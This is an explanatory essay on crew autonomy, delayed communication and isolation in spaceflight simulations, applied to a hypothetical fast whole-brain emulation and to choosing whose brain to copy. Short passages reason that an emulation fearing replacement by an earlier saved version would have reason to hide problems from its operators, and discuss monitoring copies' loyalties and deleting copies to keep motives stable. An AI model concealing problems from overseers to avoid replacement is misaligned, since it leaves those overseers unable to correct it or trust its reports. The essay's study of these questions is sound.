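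The evidence on personality is just as unsettled. In a 12-month study of Antarctic stations, teams whose members were similarly conscientious got on better and achieved more. In a 2025 computer simulation, crews with mixed personalities did better. Simulations can compare many more crews than any agency could test in a habitat, but simulated astronauts follow rules that programmers wrote. If the rules assume that different personalities complement one another, mixed crews will tend to do better. The simulation can therefore suggest which mixes to try in a real habitat, but the Antarctic study, though it covered few teams, is better evidence of how people get along.

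## How do crews cope with autonomy and delayed communication?

Mission control plans a space crew's day, watches its equipment and solves most of its technical problems. The two groups have plenty to disagree about even when they can talk freely, which they couldn't do on a flight to Mars. The crew would have to make many decisions that people on the ground make now, and wait a long time for advice on the rest.

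### Who decides during a 44-minute wait

*The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) describes a daytime team of more than 80 people who support the space station. Between 15 and 20 of them are specialists in the main control room, and the rest work in other rooms. Together they can spot a fault and work out what to do about it. Landon and colleagues cite a comparison in which the ground team had 660 years of combined experience and a four-person Mars crew had 91.

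A crew on Mars would wait up to about 44 minutes for an answer from Earth, 22 each way. For nearly two weeks, while the Sun is between the two planets, no messages get through. If the cabin sprang a leak, the crew would have to find and seal it before anyone on Earth could help. At a workshop in 2019, 20 spaceflight specialists agreed that NASA was not adequately prepared for crews to work this independently, especially when something unexpected went wrong.

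Mission control could still keep some authority. It could direct the crew closely for a limited period, or set an objective and ask for a report afterwards. It could also agree on broad aims with the crew daily or weekly and let them decide how to meet those aims. The best arrangement would change as the communication delay grows and shrinks during the flight.

Landon and colleagues report that crews find it easier to gain autonomy than to lose it, and that the hardest switch is from working by themselves to working with mission control. Specialists rated working autonomously as far more important for deep space than for the space station, but selecting only for independence might produce a crew that is slow to ask for help.

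### Fifty seconds on the space station

Researchers have briefly tested delayed communication with a working crew on the International Space Station. In *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, Palinkas, Chou and colleagues planned 16 tasks, half of them with a delay. The actual study, described in Kintz and Palinkas's *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (2016), had ten. Three astronauts and 18 people on the ground did six tasks with normal communication and four with a delay of 50 seconds each way. NASA's mission managers suggested 50 seconds because it would not endanger the station.

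The four tasks done with delayed communication were weekly cleaning, maintaining a spacesuit, loading rubbish into a cargo ship and repairing research equipment. After each task, everyone rated performance and how well they had understood one another. The astronauts also rated how well the crew had got on and how much freedom they had in each task.

According to Landon and colleagues' summary, tasks took longer with the communication delay, stress and frustration rose, and the crew's wellbeing fell. Astronauts asked longer and more detailed questions, talked their plans over with crewmates before calling, and spoke to the ground less. The person in mission control who talks to the crew spoke more slowly and repeated things.

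More autonomy was associated with better performance and wellbeing. The researchers had expected the communication delay to affect crews partly by changing how much autonomy they had, but found no sign that the delay's effect shrank once they took autonomy into account. The delay and autonomy seem to have acted separately, so giving a crew more freedom may not make up for slow answers.

This is a lot to conclude from 22 questionnaires filled in by three astronauts. A sample that small could easily miss an indirect effect. The link between autonomy and wellbeing is also partly built into the questions, because one of the three wellbeing items asked whether crew members had been free to cope with the task in their own way.

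The study's main limitation for selectors is that it can't show which astronauts coped best. NASA's Astronaut Office doubted that astronauts would answer standard questionnaires, and the researchers dropped the ones on personality, stress, mood and social support. The astronauts thought the study had too few tasks. One wanted a whole day of delayed communication, to see what happened as the crew fell further behind.

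### Crews that ran their own days

Simulations allow longer delays and bigger changes in who is in charge. Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, reviewed 52 studies and found only 15 that were relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of delay. Several took place in HERA, NASA's sealed habitat in Houston. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* covers 52 volunteers who lived there on 13 missions of 45 days each. Mission control is just outside the habitat, but NASA delays messages by up to five minutes each way.

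The table gives five simulations, with results mainly from the reviews by Landon, Karasinski and their colleagues.

| Simulation | Crew | Length | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory exploration task | 3 | 3–4 hours, after months of training | The crew set the schedule instead of mission control | Better rock samples, better mood, less of the stress hormone cortisol |
| HERA, Houston | 4 | 45 days | Messages took 3 minutes each way | One message in five reached its destination, against four in five without a delay |
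| Mars-105, Moscow | 6 | 105 days | The crew planned more of its work, and messages took 20 minutes each way | Good morale and all objectives met, but the Europeans felt less cohesion |
| HI-SEAS, Hawaii | 6 | 12 months | The crew lived with a delay and rated its own autonomy | Higher autonomy went with better performance, more cooperation and less stress |
| Mars-500, Moscow | 6 | 520 days | The delay followed the distance to Mars, from 8 seconds to about 12 minutes | Five times as many conflicts with mission control as within the crew |

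Crews mostly like autonomy and do well with it, at least in simulations. Landon and colleagues report that the highly autonomous crews in three sets of trials, one of them Mars-105, came to no harm and met their objectives. But it is hard to tell from the trials what autonomy does by itself. Karasinski and colleagues point out that the Mars-105 crew was given autonomy and delayed communication at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. In a 2011 NASA undersea trial, the crew worked under close direction on days 4 and 6 and with more freedom on days 10 and 11. The crew was more cohesive in the second phase, but its members had also had several more days to get to know one another. At HI-SEAS, enjoyment may have made people feel freer, rather than the reverse.

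The laboratory study has the cleanest design, because the researchers decided which teams got autonomy and varied contact with mission control separately. But it lasted only a few hours, and a team that enjoys autonomy for that long may not enjoy it for a year.

Crew autonomy may make things harder for people on the ground. Mission controllers in the autonomy trials reported confusion about their role. In one simulation that gave the crew and flight controllers new tools for handling a delay, the crew's workload fell as the delay grew, while the controllers' workload rose.

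Karasinski and colleagues also interviewed 13 people, including five who had lived in HERA and five researchers. Interviewees said that delay led to fewer interruptions and less micromanagement, and that crew members relied more on one another. Some crews bonded as a result, but some people were severely lonely. The interviewees also thought that people overestimate how well they'll handle a delay. If they're right, selectors would learn little by asking candidates whether they'd mind a delay, and would do better to test them under one.

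### Answers to an old question

In an emergency, a five-minute communication delay may be as bad as a twenty-minute one. Palinkas and colleagues describe an undersea trial in which the crew handled urgent, unfamiliar problems with no delay, a five-minute delay and a ten-minute delay each way. The crew felt that a five-minute delay was the same as having no contact. One participant said, "Whether it was 5 minutes or 20 minutes, we were on our own". In a simulated lionfish sting, the delay between the crew and the doctor put the patient's safety at risk. Controllers were also responding to what they had last seen, after the crew had already moved on.

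Crews in HERA dealt with delayed communication by ignoring messages that were out of date. This is sensible when the advice is about a job they've already finished, but more dangerous when the message contains a warning about a problem they haven't thought of.

A longer delay can be easier to handle than a shorter one. In field trials on Earth that simulated Mars exploration, the supporting scientists made more "frantic" decisions with a five-minute delay than with a longer one, because they thought they could still influence what the explorers were doing. With the longer delay, they knew they mostly couldn't and took a more measured approach.

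Training helps with some of this. Researchers have taught crews and controllers to start each message with its topic, give the time, repeat critical information and acknowledge what they receive. Crew members with this training rated their exchanges about as effective on delayed days as on normal days, while untrained crew members rated delayed exchanges much lower. People who have learned a method may be inclined to think it worked, but the training is cheap and probably improves communication more than choosing slightly better communicators would.

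In realistic simulations of medical emergencies, crews that could talk to a flight surgeon in real time still worked better as a team and followed the critical steps more closely than crews that couldn't.

### Anger at the ground

Psychologists call it displacement when people direct anger at a safer target than the person who caused it. Landon and colleagues cite studies of Mir and space station crews in which people tended to displace bad feelings onto mission control, perhaps to stay on good terms with their crewmates. An astronaut furious about a colleague's mess might snap at a controller about tomorrow's schedule.

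It's hard to tell displacement from a fair complaint. Mission control does sometimes overload crews, as it did on Skylab 4, and most people argue more with their boss than with their coworkers. The conflicts in Mars-500 could be displacement or ordinary grumbling about a boss. There would be better evidence of displacement if complaints about mission control rose whenever the crew itself became tense.

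Landon and colleagues suggest that a long delay could affect displacement in two opposite ways. If the crew can't easily argue with the ground, its members may turn their anger on each other, which would be worse because they can't get away from each other. Or mission control may seem even more like a group of outsiders and get more of the blame. Another outlet, such as a private journal, might help in either case.

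Verhoeven, Kramer and Shuffler (2022), in *Multiteam Systems in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, interviewed ten current and former NASA personnel, including astronauts and flight controllers. All ten described problems that arise when teams see themselves as separate groups. One called the ground "a collective monster that is not sensitive to our needs". Three raised trust, and the examples included people who withheld information from another team or blamed it wrongly for a mistake. (The interviewers took notes and made no recordings, so the quotations may not be exact.)

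Withheld information matters more as crews gain autonomy, because the ground knows only what they choose to report. Crews and controllers need a shared understanding of what is broken, what the crew is doing and what matters most. In a study of the three Skylab crews, this understanding improved when crew and ground worked on a task together and declined when they worked apart. Autonomy may therefore make it harder for the ground to help a crew later.

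Ground controllers may not notice a crew growing distant from them. During SIRIUS-19, a simulated mission in Moscow, controllers felt closer to the crew than the crew felt to them, and rated their own contribution to its success higher than the crew rated it. Karasinski and colleagues report that the communication delay had little effect on how connected the crew felt. The feeling may instead have faded as the mission went on, especially after the midpoint. In other simulations, commanders' written messages to the ground became shorter over time.

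*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* describes a "detachment" in Mars-500 that can lead crews to resist mission control's recommendations. The proposed causes are growing autonomy and losing sight of Earth. Of these, only autonomy can explain the detachment in Mars-500, because the volunteers were confined to a building in Moscow and never left Earth.

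### Better at repairs, worse at puzzles

Leslie DeChurch and Noshir Contractor of Northwestern University studied a dozen simulated missions in Houston and Moscow between 2016 and 2020. According to Kellogg Insight's *Houston, We Have a Solution* (2025), crews got better over time at tasks they had trained for, such as repairs and operating equipment, but worse at open-ended problems that required creativity or a solution that wasn't in a manual. In its fourth month, a crew like this might replace a pump faster than it did in the first, but take longer to work out why the pumps keep failing.

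Practice could easily explain the improvement. The decline could come from monotony, tiredness or hearing the same few people's ideas every day. Crews might also have become bored with the researchers' puzzles. Comparing the crews with teams who did the same puzzles while living at home would help settle this. Kellogg Insight gives no figures for the size of either change, but Contractor says the pattern appeared on several missions.

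If the decline is real, it affects the ability that a Mars crew would need most. Parisi and colleagues note that mission control now does almost all the creative problem-solving, and a Mars crew would have to take it over. Selectors assess applicants' problem-solving when the applicants are fresh. Someone who excels at it during a week in Houston could be much worse at it after a year in a small vehicle, and the size of the drop may differ from person to person. To measure the drop, selectors would need to test candidates late in a long simulation.

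DeChurch and Contractor recommend that leadership pass to whoever knows most about the problem at hand. This can go wrong when nobody outside the crew can settle a dispute. In an eight-month simulation in Russia, one crew member had to leave after an accident. The others disagreed about what had happened and split into factions with rival leaders. DeChurch considers such a split worse than having one person in charge.

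The two researchers have also built software that forecasts how a crew will get along, so it can, for instance, give two people who are about to clash a shared task they're both good at. Early tests suggest it works better when the crew controls it than when outside observers do.

### A year on simulated Mars

NASA's year-long missions in Houston come closest to combining high autonomy, long delays and long isolation. A NASA podcast about the habitat describes communication delays of 3 to 23 minutes, and two weeks when the crew had no e-mail or help from Earth. Nathan Jones, the medical officer on the first mission, told SciTechDaily that even deciding when to communicate was important. An exchange took about an hour, so the crew had to think about which observations were worth sending.

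After that mission, a researcher interviewed in Texas Standard's *Back on ‘Earth’* called it "a paradigm shift" to have four people manage spacewalks, exercise and meals fairly autonomously. The researchers were still analysing the data, and wanted to learn when autonomous crews need support and when they ask for it. The second mission ended on 31 October 2026 (NASA, 2026). *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation* (Kluger, 2026) reports that it also had delayed e-mails, but the mission is too recent to show much about how crews cope.

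The two missions involved only eight people in total, all on Earth. In a 2022 NASA review, Landon and colleagues found no study of high crew autonomy over long periods in space. Pagnini, Manzey and colleagues, experts invited by the European Space Agency, reached much the same view in *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration* (2023).

Parisi and colleagues found no experiment that tested problem-solving with a 22-minute delay. The four closest used a five-minute delay. The space station study, which used a 50-second delay, included four delayed tasks of perhaps an hour each. Unless agencies run much longer trials in orbit, the first crew to spend months in space making most of its own decisions may be a crew travelling to Mars.

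## What would a fast, isolated emulated mind face?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and researchers who expect it to happen mostly think it is decades away, so any account of what an emulated person would go through is conditional. It can still be fairly specific, because how much time a sped-up mind would experience is simple arithmetic, and people have spent long periods alone in caves, on boats and in prison cells.

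### Flies now, people much later

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation, which matches what a brain does by any means, from emulation, which does so by reproducing the internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

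The best results so far come from fruit flies. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. A month later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, described a model of a female fly's nervous system with 172,433 neurons. They took its wiring from a map and its other settings from an earlier model, then connected it to a simulated body without training it. The simulated fly walked around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources, compared with 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had.

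The wiring alone did not reproduce everything correctly. A smell activated 68% of the cells that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, and the activity continued after the smell was gone. To fix this, the researchers cut the strength of one class of connections to 15% of what the map implied. If a human emulation had a similar error in the circuits that govern mood, it could undo any benefit of selecting for emotional stability.

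Work on human brains is far behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human sample mapped in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2024 simulation of all 86 billion neurons in highly simplified form. It used 14,000 GPUs and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, or 1/120 of real speed. The wiring was an educated guess based on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain.

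The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish are three to eight years away, and a human emulation a few decades away. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data rather than hardware. Stanford plans to collect five years of new data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, although The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model trained this way might match the recordings for the wrong reasons, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation.

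An emulated person isolated for months would also need to learn and form new memories, which requires the connections between neurons to change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical 2026 memo whose author worked out many of its estimates with an AI system, points out that most current models keep these connections fixed. A person emulated that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. The rules by which connections change over days are much less well understood than the firing of neurons. If engineers got them slightly wrong, the memo suggests, the result might resemble someone on a long course of drugs, recognisably the same person but with altered emotions and personality.

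### Seventeen minutes for a reply

The same memo gives reasons to doubt that emulations could run at high speeds. It estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs and could run at up to about five times human speed. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the processors must exchange results between steps. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in a microsecond, about as long as one message takes to travel between computers and back.

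At a speed-up of 1,000, each step must finish in a tenth of a microsecond, during which light travels 30 metres. The machine would therefore have to be very compact, or its distant parts would have to synchronise less often. The second option is conceivable, since signals take several milliseconds to cross a living brain. The speed-up of 1,000 is hypothetical, and the table includes lower speeds for comparison.

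| What happens outside | Subjective time at 5× | At 100× | At 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone takes one second to reply | 5 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Someone speaks a ten-second sentence | 50 seconds | 17 minutes | nearly 3 hours |
| Someone spends ten minutes writing a letter | 50 minutes | 17 hours | a week |
| The staff go home for eight hours | 40 hours | 33 days | 333 days |
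| The staff go home from Friday evening to Monday morning (63 hours) | 13 days | 9 months | 7 years |

At five times human speed, a conversation with someone outside would be tedious but possible. At 1,000 times, the emulation would wait longer for a reply than a crew on Mars. Somebody outside would have to read a message, think and answer within 2.6 seconds to match the crew's 44-minute wait for an answer from Earth.

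If one person wrote to the emulation for a whole eight-hour shift at 40 words a minute, they would produce about 19,000 words. The emulation would receive them over 333 subjective days, at 58 words a day. Books, films and letters prepared in advance would be much easier to supply and could keep a fast reader busy for years, but the emulation couldn't use them to get replies to its questions.

Astronauts might have a half-hour private talk with a psychologist every two weeks. An emulated mind running at full speed could not keep that schedule in its own time, because it would experience each talk as lasting three weeks, and the next would be due before the first ended.

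At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through the 520 days of Mars-500, the longest simulated space mission, in 12.5 hours. Valeri Polyakov's 437 days on Mir, the longest single spaceflight, would take 10.5 hours. A fault that took a subjective year to appear would show up in less than nine hours. Operators could therefore run long trials quickly, but the emulated person would still live through the whole year each time.

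### What carries over from crews

Like a polar winter crew, a fast emulation could not get help quickly. If its surroundings broke down and an engineer needed ten minutes to repair them, the wait would feel like a week to the emulation. If calling for help made the software pause the emulation, the help would seem to arrive at once, but this works only if the emulation calls. Astronauts hide problems because they fear being grounded, and an emulation that expected its operators to replace it with an earlier version would have a similar reason to keep quiet.

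A fast emulated mind would also face communication delays, and its speed would make them much worse. Crews in NASA's Houston habitat coped with delays by ignoring outdated messages, but for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, nearly every message would be outdated.

Confinement would take a different form for an emulation. Its operators could give it a simulated mountain range to walk in, more space than any crew has had, but the range would contain only what they put there. A lone emulation would not face the gossip that winterers complained about, although its operators could in principle record everything it did and much of what it felt.

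An emulated mind would not face cold, altitude or physical danger unless someone simulated them. A simulated sun could rise every 24 subjective hours, sparing the emulation the darkness that seems to lower mood in polar winters. The emulation would presumably still need to sleep, because the brain it copies does.

### No end date, and a pause button

An emulation's operators could easily set a date for the end of its isolation, though they might not want to tell it the date. At a speed-up of 1,000, they could promise it a one-year tour of duty followed by a slower life among other people, and the tour would take about nine hours of ordinary time.

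A paused mind experiences nothing, but the emulation would know that it could be paused at any moment and that everyone it knew might be years older when it resumed. Restarting from a saved version is more serious. The restarted emulation would remember nothing that happened after the save, and the version that had lived through that time would be gone. A copy would remember agreeing to the scan and would then learn that another copy had the job, the name and perhaps the family.

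*Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) argues that uploading could only partly relieve the fear of death, because an uploaded person could still cease to exist. It lists helplessness, loss of control and uncertainty among the things people fear about death. An emulation that others can delete would have reason to feel all three. People get used to a lot, but nobody knows how a person would adapt to this.

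Linssen and Lemmens also argue that an emulation would need a body. The brain regions that handle sight and movement are densely connected to those that handle planning and judgement, so you can't emulate the thinking part alone. Like Mandelbaum, they think engineers could provide a body, and they add that the nerves entering and leaving the spine use a fairly simple code. The body could be a simulation or a robot.

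A robot body is a poor option for a fast emulation. At a speed-up of 1,000, a cup knocked off a table would take more than six minutes to reach the floor, and a human-sized arm would barely seem to move. The emulation would therefore need simulated surroundings that ran as fast as it did, and its operators might skimp on them.

When Minnick and colleagues replayed the same leg commands in their fly with its senses switched off, it reached 2% of the odour sources instead of 95%. This shows, in a very simple case, how much the senses matter for navigation. The nearest evidence on wellbeing comes from McGill University in the early 1950s, where psychologists paid students to lie in a small lit room wearing frosted goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs, with a constant hum in the background. Few lasted more than two or three days, and many had hallucinations.

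Some of that was probably suggestion. In 1964, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary room for four hours. Those who first had a medical interview and received a "panic button" reported more of the symptoms than those who hadn't. Still, a badly made simulation might provide roughly the same hum and blur for days on end, and an emulated mind might not be able to leave as the students could.

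### People who chose to be alone

Crews are a doubtful guide to a mind that runs alone, because their worst problems are often with one another. People who have lived alone are a closer comparison. The table lists some of the best-known volunteers and how much outside time their isolation would take for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed.

| Person | Setting | Time alone | At 1,000× | What happened |
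|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Byrd | Antarctic weather hut, 1934 | 4½ months | 3 hours | Fumes from his stove poisoned him, and colleagues came to rescue him |
| Michel Siffre | Cave in the Alps, 1962 | 2 months | 1½ hours | Lost track of time and thought it was 20 August on 14 September |
| Michel Siffre | Cave in Texas, 1972 | About 6 months | 5 hours | Became depressed and thought of suicide |
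| Robin Knox-Johnston | Sailing round the world, 1968–69 | 312 days | 7½ hours | Won the race and stayed well |
| Donald Crowhurst | Same race | About 8 months | 6 hours | Faked his position, lost touch with reality and almost certainly drowned himself |
| Jon Sanders | Three times round the world, 1986–88 | 657 days | 16 hours | Finished |
| Beatriz Flamini | Cave in Spain, 2021–23 | 500 days | 12 hours | Thought about 160 days had passed, and said she had not wanted to leave |

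Some people can evidently live alone for well over a year without obvious harm. But the list is biased towards success, because people remember records. It also mixes several kinds of isolation. Byrd and the sailors had radios, at least for part of the time, and Flamini's support team brought her food and took away her rubbish. She also came up for eight days when equipment failed, though she spent them alone in a tent.

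Siffre is the most useful case because he isolated himself more than once. After two months, he had little worse than a confused sense of the date, but during his longer stay in Texas he became so lonely that he tried to befriend a mouse, and accidentally killed it while trying to catch it. The length of the stay may not explain the difference, because he was also ten years older and the Texas study put him through many more tests. Véronique Le Guen spent 111 days in a French cave in 1988 and killed herself just over a year later, though nobody knows how much the cave contributed.

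### People who did not choose

Prisons have the longest records of isolation. The United Nations' Mandela Rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and forbid it for more than 15 days in a row. An emulated mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 15 days in less than 22 minutes of ordinary time.

Researchers examining New York City's jail records from 2010 to 2013 found that about 7% of admissions involved some solitary confinement, and this group accounted for 53% of all acts of self-harm. The difference remained large after they adjusted for age, length of stay and serious mental illness. Isolation can't explain the whole difference, because staff are more likely to isolate people who are already in trouble, and some prisoners hurt themselves to get out of their cells.

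A Colorado study that followed about 250 male prisoners for a year found, by contrast, that those in solitary mostly did not get worse. Critics replied that many men in the comparison group had also spent time in isolation, and that the study relied heavily on what prisoners said about themselves. Individuals also differ widely. Albert Woodfox spent more than 40 years in solitary, mostly in Louisiana's Angola prison, a span that an emulated mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience in about two weeks. He wrote a lucid memoir after his release in 2016.

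The gap in outcomes between volunteers and prisoners doesn't measure the effect of consent alone. Volunteers usually have a task, an expected end, admiring supporters and a way to quit, while prisoners often have none of these and are more likely to have been ill beforehand. The ability to leave probably explains an important part of the gap.

Crowhurst's voyage shows how consent can lapse. He chose to sail, but he had mortgaged his business to pay for the boat and then lied about his progress, so going home meant ruin and exposure. An emulation could be similarly trapped. The person who volunteers for the scan is free to refuse, but the emulation can stop only if its operators let it. Unless a request to stop always worked, its situation would be closer to a prisoner's than to Flamini's.

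### Would it have to be alone?

People who debate emulation as a route to advanced AI disagree about whether any of this matters. One side worries about what very long subjective time and little company would do to an ordinary human mind.

An emulated mind would not have to be alone. Several emulations running at the same speed could talk to one another without delay, and early humans lived in small bands, so a small group might be enough company. Emulating a second person should be easy once you can emulate the first. The group would face the same problems as crews, such as cliques and quarrels over trivial things, but crews mostly get through those.

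The rejoinder is that early hardware might be able to run only one mind. A government or company with the only working machine might then have to choose between running someone alone and waiting. The lone emulation could slow down to talk to people outside, but it would give up much of its speed. Suppose it runs at 1,000 times human speed, except for one half-hour conversation at normal speed in each subjective day. Its average speed-up falls to 46. With one conversation a fortnight, it is still only about 400. (If *f* is the share of subjective time spent at normal speed and *S* is the full speed-up, the average is 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*S*).)

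Defenders of the small-group reply can answer that a machine able to run one mind at 1,000 times human speed can do enough calculation to run ten minds at 100 times. If so, an operator who can run one very fast emulation could instead run several slower ones together, and leaving an emulation alone would be the operator's choice.

This is right about calculation but may be wrong about memory. In the memo's estimates, the number of GPUs depends on the memory needed to store the state of every connection in the brain, active or not. Emulating ten different people takes ten times the storage of emulating one, however slowly they run. A machine that held one brain in a small amount of very fast memory could run it extremely quickly and still have no room to emulate a companion.

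The memo's machine would be too slow to cause the worst isolation. At five times human speed, an emulation could talk to people outside, though a one-second reply would feel like five seconds. The danger arises when hardware is fast but has too little memory for a group, or when an operator has room for a group but uses it for something else.

### Hanson's crowded cities

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world where emulated minds, which he calls ems, have plenty of company. He expects ems to number in the billions or more and to do nearly all the work. Employers would copy the most productive people thousands of times, so an em might already have met many other copies of the colleagues in its office. Copies of the same person would form clans that pooled money and gave advice. Ems' simulated homes could be as comfortable as they liked, even though most ems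 would earn only enough to pay for their hardware.

Speed separates people in this world more than distance does. Ems that run at the same speed can be friends, but one that takes a job at a hundred times its old speed loses touch with everybody it knew. Fast ems that need physical bodies use very small ones, millimetres tall for a speed-up of about 1,000, because small limbs can move quickly enough for them. That would solve the problem of the falling cup, but the ems would have to live among very small things.

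Hanson also expects that many copies would be made for a day's work and then deleted, and that they would see this as something like forgetting an evening, since other copies with almost the same memories carry on. Not every em would have to feel this way, because those who didn't mind would accept such jobs and employers would make more of them. The psychology is speculative, but this kind of selection could produce a population that tolerated conditions most people would hate.

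His picture assumes that emulation arrives before AI can do most human work, which already looks doubtful in 2026. The memo estimates that running one emulation would cost around $40,000 an hour, against about $200 for a senior professional, and predicts that AI will do almost any mental task better and more cheaply. Without employers who want billions of emulated workers, the first emulations would more likely be a few expensive research projects than a crowd.

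A small band would still be possible. The memo calculates that 1% of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations, if anyone knew how to make them. At the memo's prices, though, giving one emulation a single companion, both running at five times human speed, would cost about $70 million per subjective year.

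## What carries over to choosing a mind to copy?

The closest thing to published advice on whose brain to emulate, if that became possible, is *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018). It borrows from NASA's early astronaut programmes the use of volunteers, age limits, and a long training period in which candidates could learn what they were agreeing to and withdraw. It also borrows the Human Genome Project's rule against using its own staff, who might feel pressure to volunteer. But it doesn't discuss how well NASA's selection predicted behaviour or use the Antarctic research.

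Crew selection combines psychiatric exclusion, a list of skills drawn from a job analysis, trials, the choice of companions, monitoring, and a fixed term with a return home. Some of these would work for emulations much as they do for crews, and some would work better, but a fixed term could become something quite different for them.

### Psychiatric exclusion

The crew evidence supports rejecting people with serious disorders, but it does not show that everyone else will stay well. Friedman and Bui (2017), in *A Psychiatric Formulary for Long-Duration Spaceflight*, report that 3% of US Navy personnel at Antarctic stations in the 1960s developed psychiatric disorders despite screening, three times the rate elsewhere.

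Feygin and colleagues would exclude people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, or antisocial, narcissistic or borderline personality disorder, and anyone convicted of a violent crime. The rule has few drawbacks. It would carry over if the emulation preserved whatever kept the template mentally healthy, but it may not. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that cheap emulations could predispose people to mental disorders, or create new ones, because of what engineers chose to leave out. Interviewing the template could not detect disorders that arise this way.

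Psychiatric screening of the template would also go out of date quickly if the emulation ran fast. Friedman and Bui describe an estimate for Mars crews that assumes 6% of people per year develop a serious psychiatric problem during the voyage. If that rate applied to an emulation and stayed constant, the emulation would have about a 45% chance of a serious problem within ten subjective years. At a speed-up of 1,000, those ten years would pass in less than four days.

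### Skills for a job nobody has done

Job analysis carries over as a method, though NASA's list of skills doesn't. Experts who rated the skills scored them quite differently for a station stay than for a trip to Mars, so there's no reason to expect either set of scores to fit an emulation. Feygin and colleagues think the choice should depend on what the emulation is for. They would favour people who are good at finding problems over people who are good at solving them, because they expect software to learn to solve problems more easily than to find them.

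Some of their other preferences show the risk of choosing traits without evidence from isolated settings. They want a template who is happy with life, so they would look for people who value achievement, stimulation and self-direction, which research they cite links to happiness. But in Antarctica, men with a strong need for achievement got worse ratings from their crewmates, and someone who craves new experiences may be miserable where little new happens. The Antarctic evidence is weak, but it comes from a setting much closer to that of an isolated emulation.

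A panel of experts on the emulation's job would have to guess, as the experts on Mars missions did. For a mind that will run alone, solo sailors and people who have lived in caves may be better sources than astronauts.

### Trials, companions and monitoring

Space agencies can't try out an applicant on the way to Mars, and the longest confinement test any of them is known to have used recently lasted a week. Laboratories have kept volunteers for longer. *Psychological Screening for Exceptional Environments* describes a sleep research group that has chosen volunteers with questionnaires and a clinical interview for 30 years. In a demanding 39-day study, a very high percentage finished, said they were satisfied and were willing to come back. This is encouraging, but the study had no unscreened comparison group, and trained staff looked after the volunteers throughout. An emulation could spend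 its trial in the actual surroundings for the full length of the job, but a copy would have to live through that trial.

The advice on crew composition, to avoid faultlines and rival leaders, would apply to a group of emulations made from different people but not to a mind running alone.

Astronauts' reluctance to report problems has made monitoring harder. NASA's *Evidence Report* on behavioural risks describes work on methods that would detect changes without relying on crew reports. Operators could in principle do this easily with an emulation, because the whole state of its brain would be in their computer. Shulman (2010) expects in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that direct observation of the software, together with psychological tests, would give a clear picture of a copy's loyalties.

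Linssen and Koene point out that nobody can yet, in general, read meaning from the firing of neurons, so the early operators of an emulation would probably have all the data and little idea what it meant. If they did learn to read it, the emulation would have no private thoughts, and its counsellors would not be separate from its overseers unless the operators arranged it.

Treatment would also have to keep up with the emulation's speed. *Automated Psychotherapy in a Spaceflight Environment* considers software therapy for astronauts, on the grounds that selection has never produced people immune to mental health problems. Unlike a human therapist, an automated one could run as fast as its patient if the hardware allowed.

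### A term that ends in deletion

Every crew studied expected to go home, so there's no direct evidence of how crews would behave without a return date. The case for a fixed term relies on evidence from people isolated for other reasons, mainly the contrast between volunteers who could leave and prisoners who couldn't.

An astronaut who agrees to six months in orbit is the one who spends them there, but an emulation would do work that the person it was copied from agreed to. Feygin and colleagues ask whether a contract would legally bind an emulation that had no part in signing it, and whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working because it no longer saw the value of the project. The emulation would remember signing, which makes the question about the contract harder. But the person who was copied signed without knowing what isolation at high speed is like, and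 only the emulation would experience it.

Shulman describes a different kind of fixed term. Because a copy's values might change with experience, its operators would delete it after a short period of work and start a new copy from the same saved version. Shulman suggests that copies would consent to this if they belonged to what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Unlike a winterer's return date, which protects the winterer, this arrangement would mainly protect the operators and the group's aims by keeping the workforce's motives stable.

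### Trial runs and the people in them

Trial runs of emulations could supply the performance data that astronaut selection lacks. Operators could scan several volunteers, run a copy of each through a subjective year in isolation, and compare the copies' performance with the volunteers' selection scores. They could also test copies of people the psychologists had rejected, whom no space agency would put on a real crew, to find out whether the rejections were right.

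The data could accumulate quickly. Friedman and Bui put NASA's whole history of human spaceflight at roughly 120 person-years. A machine running one mind at 1,000 times human speed would produce that much experience in 44 days.

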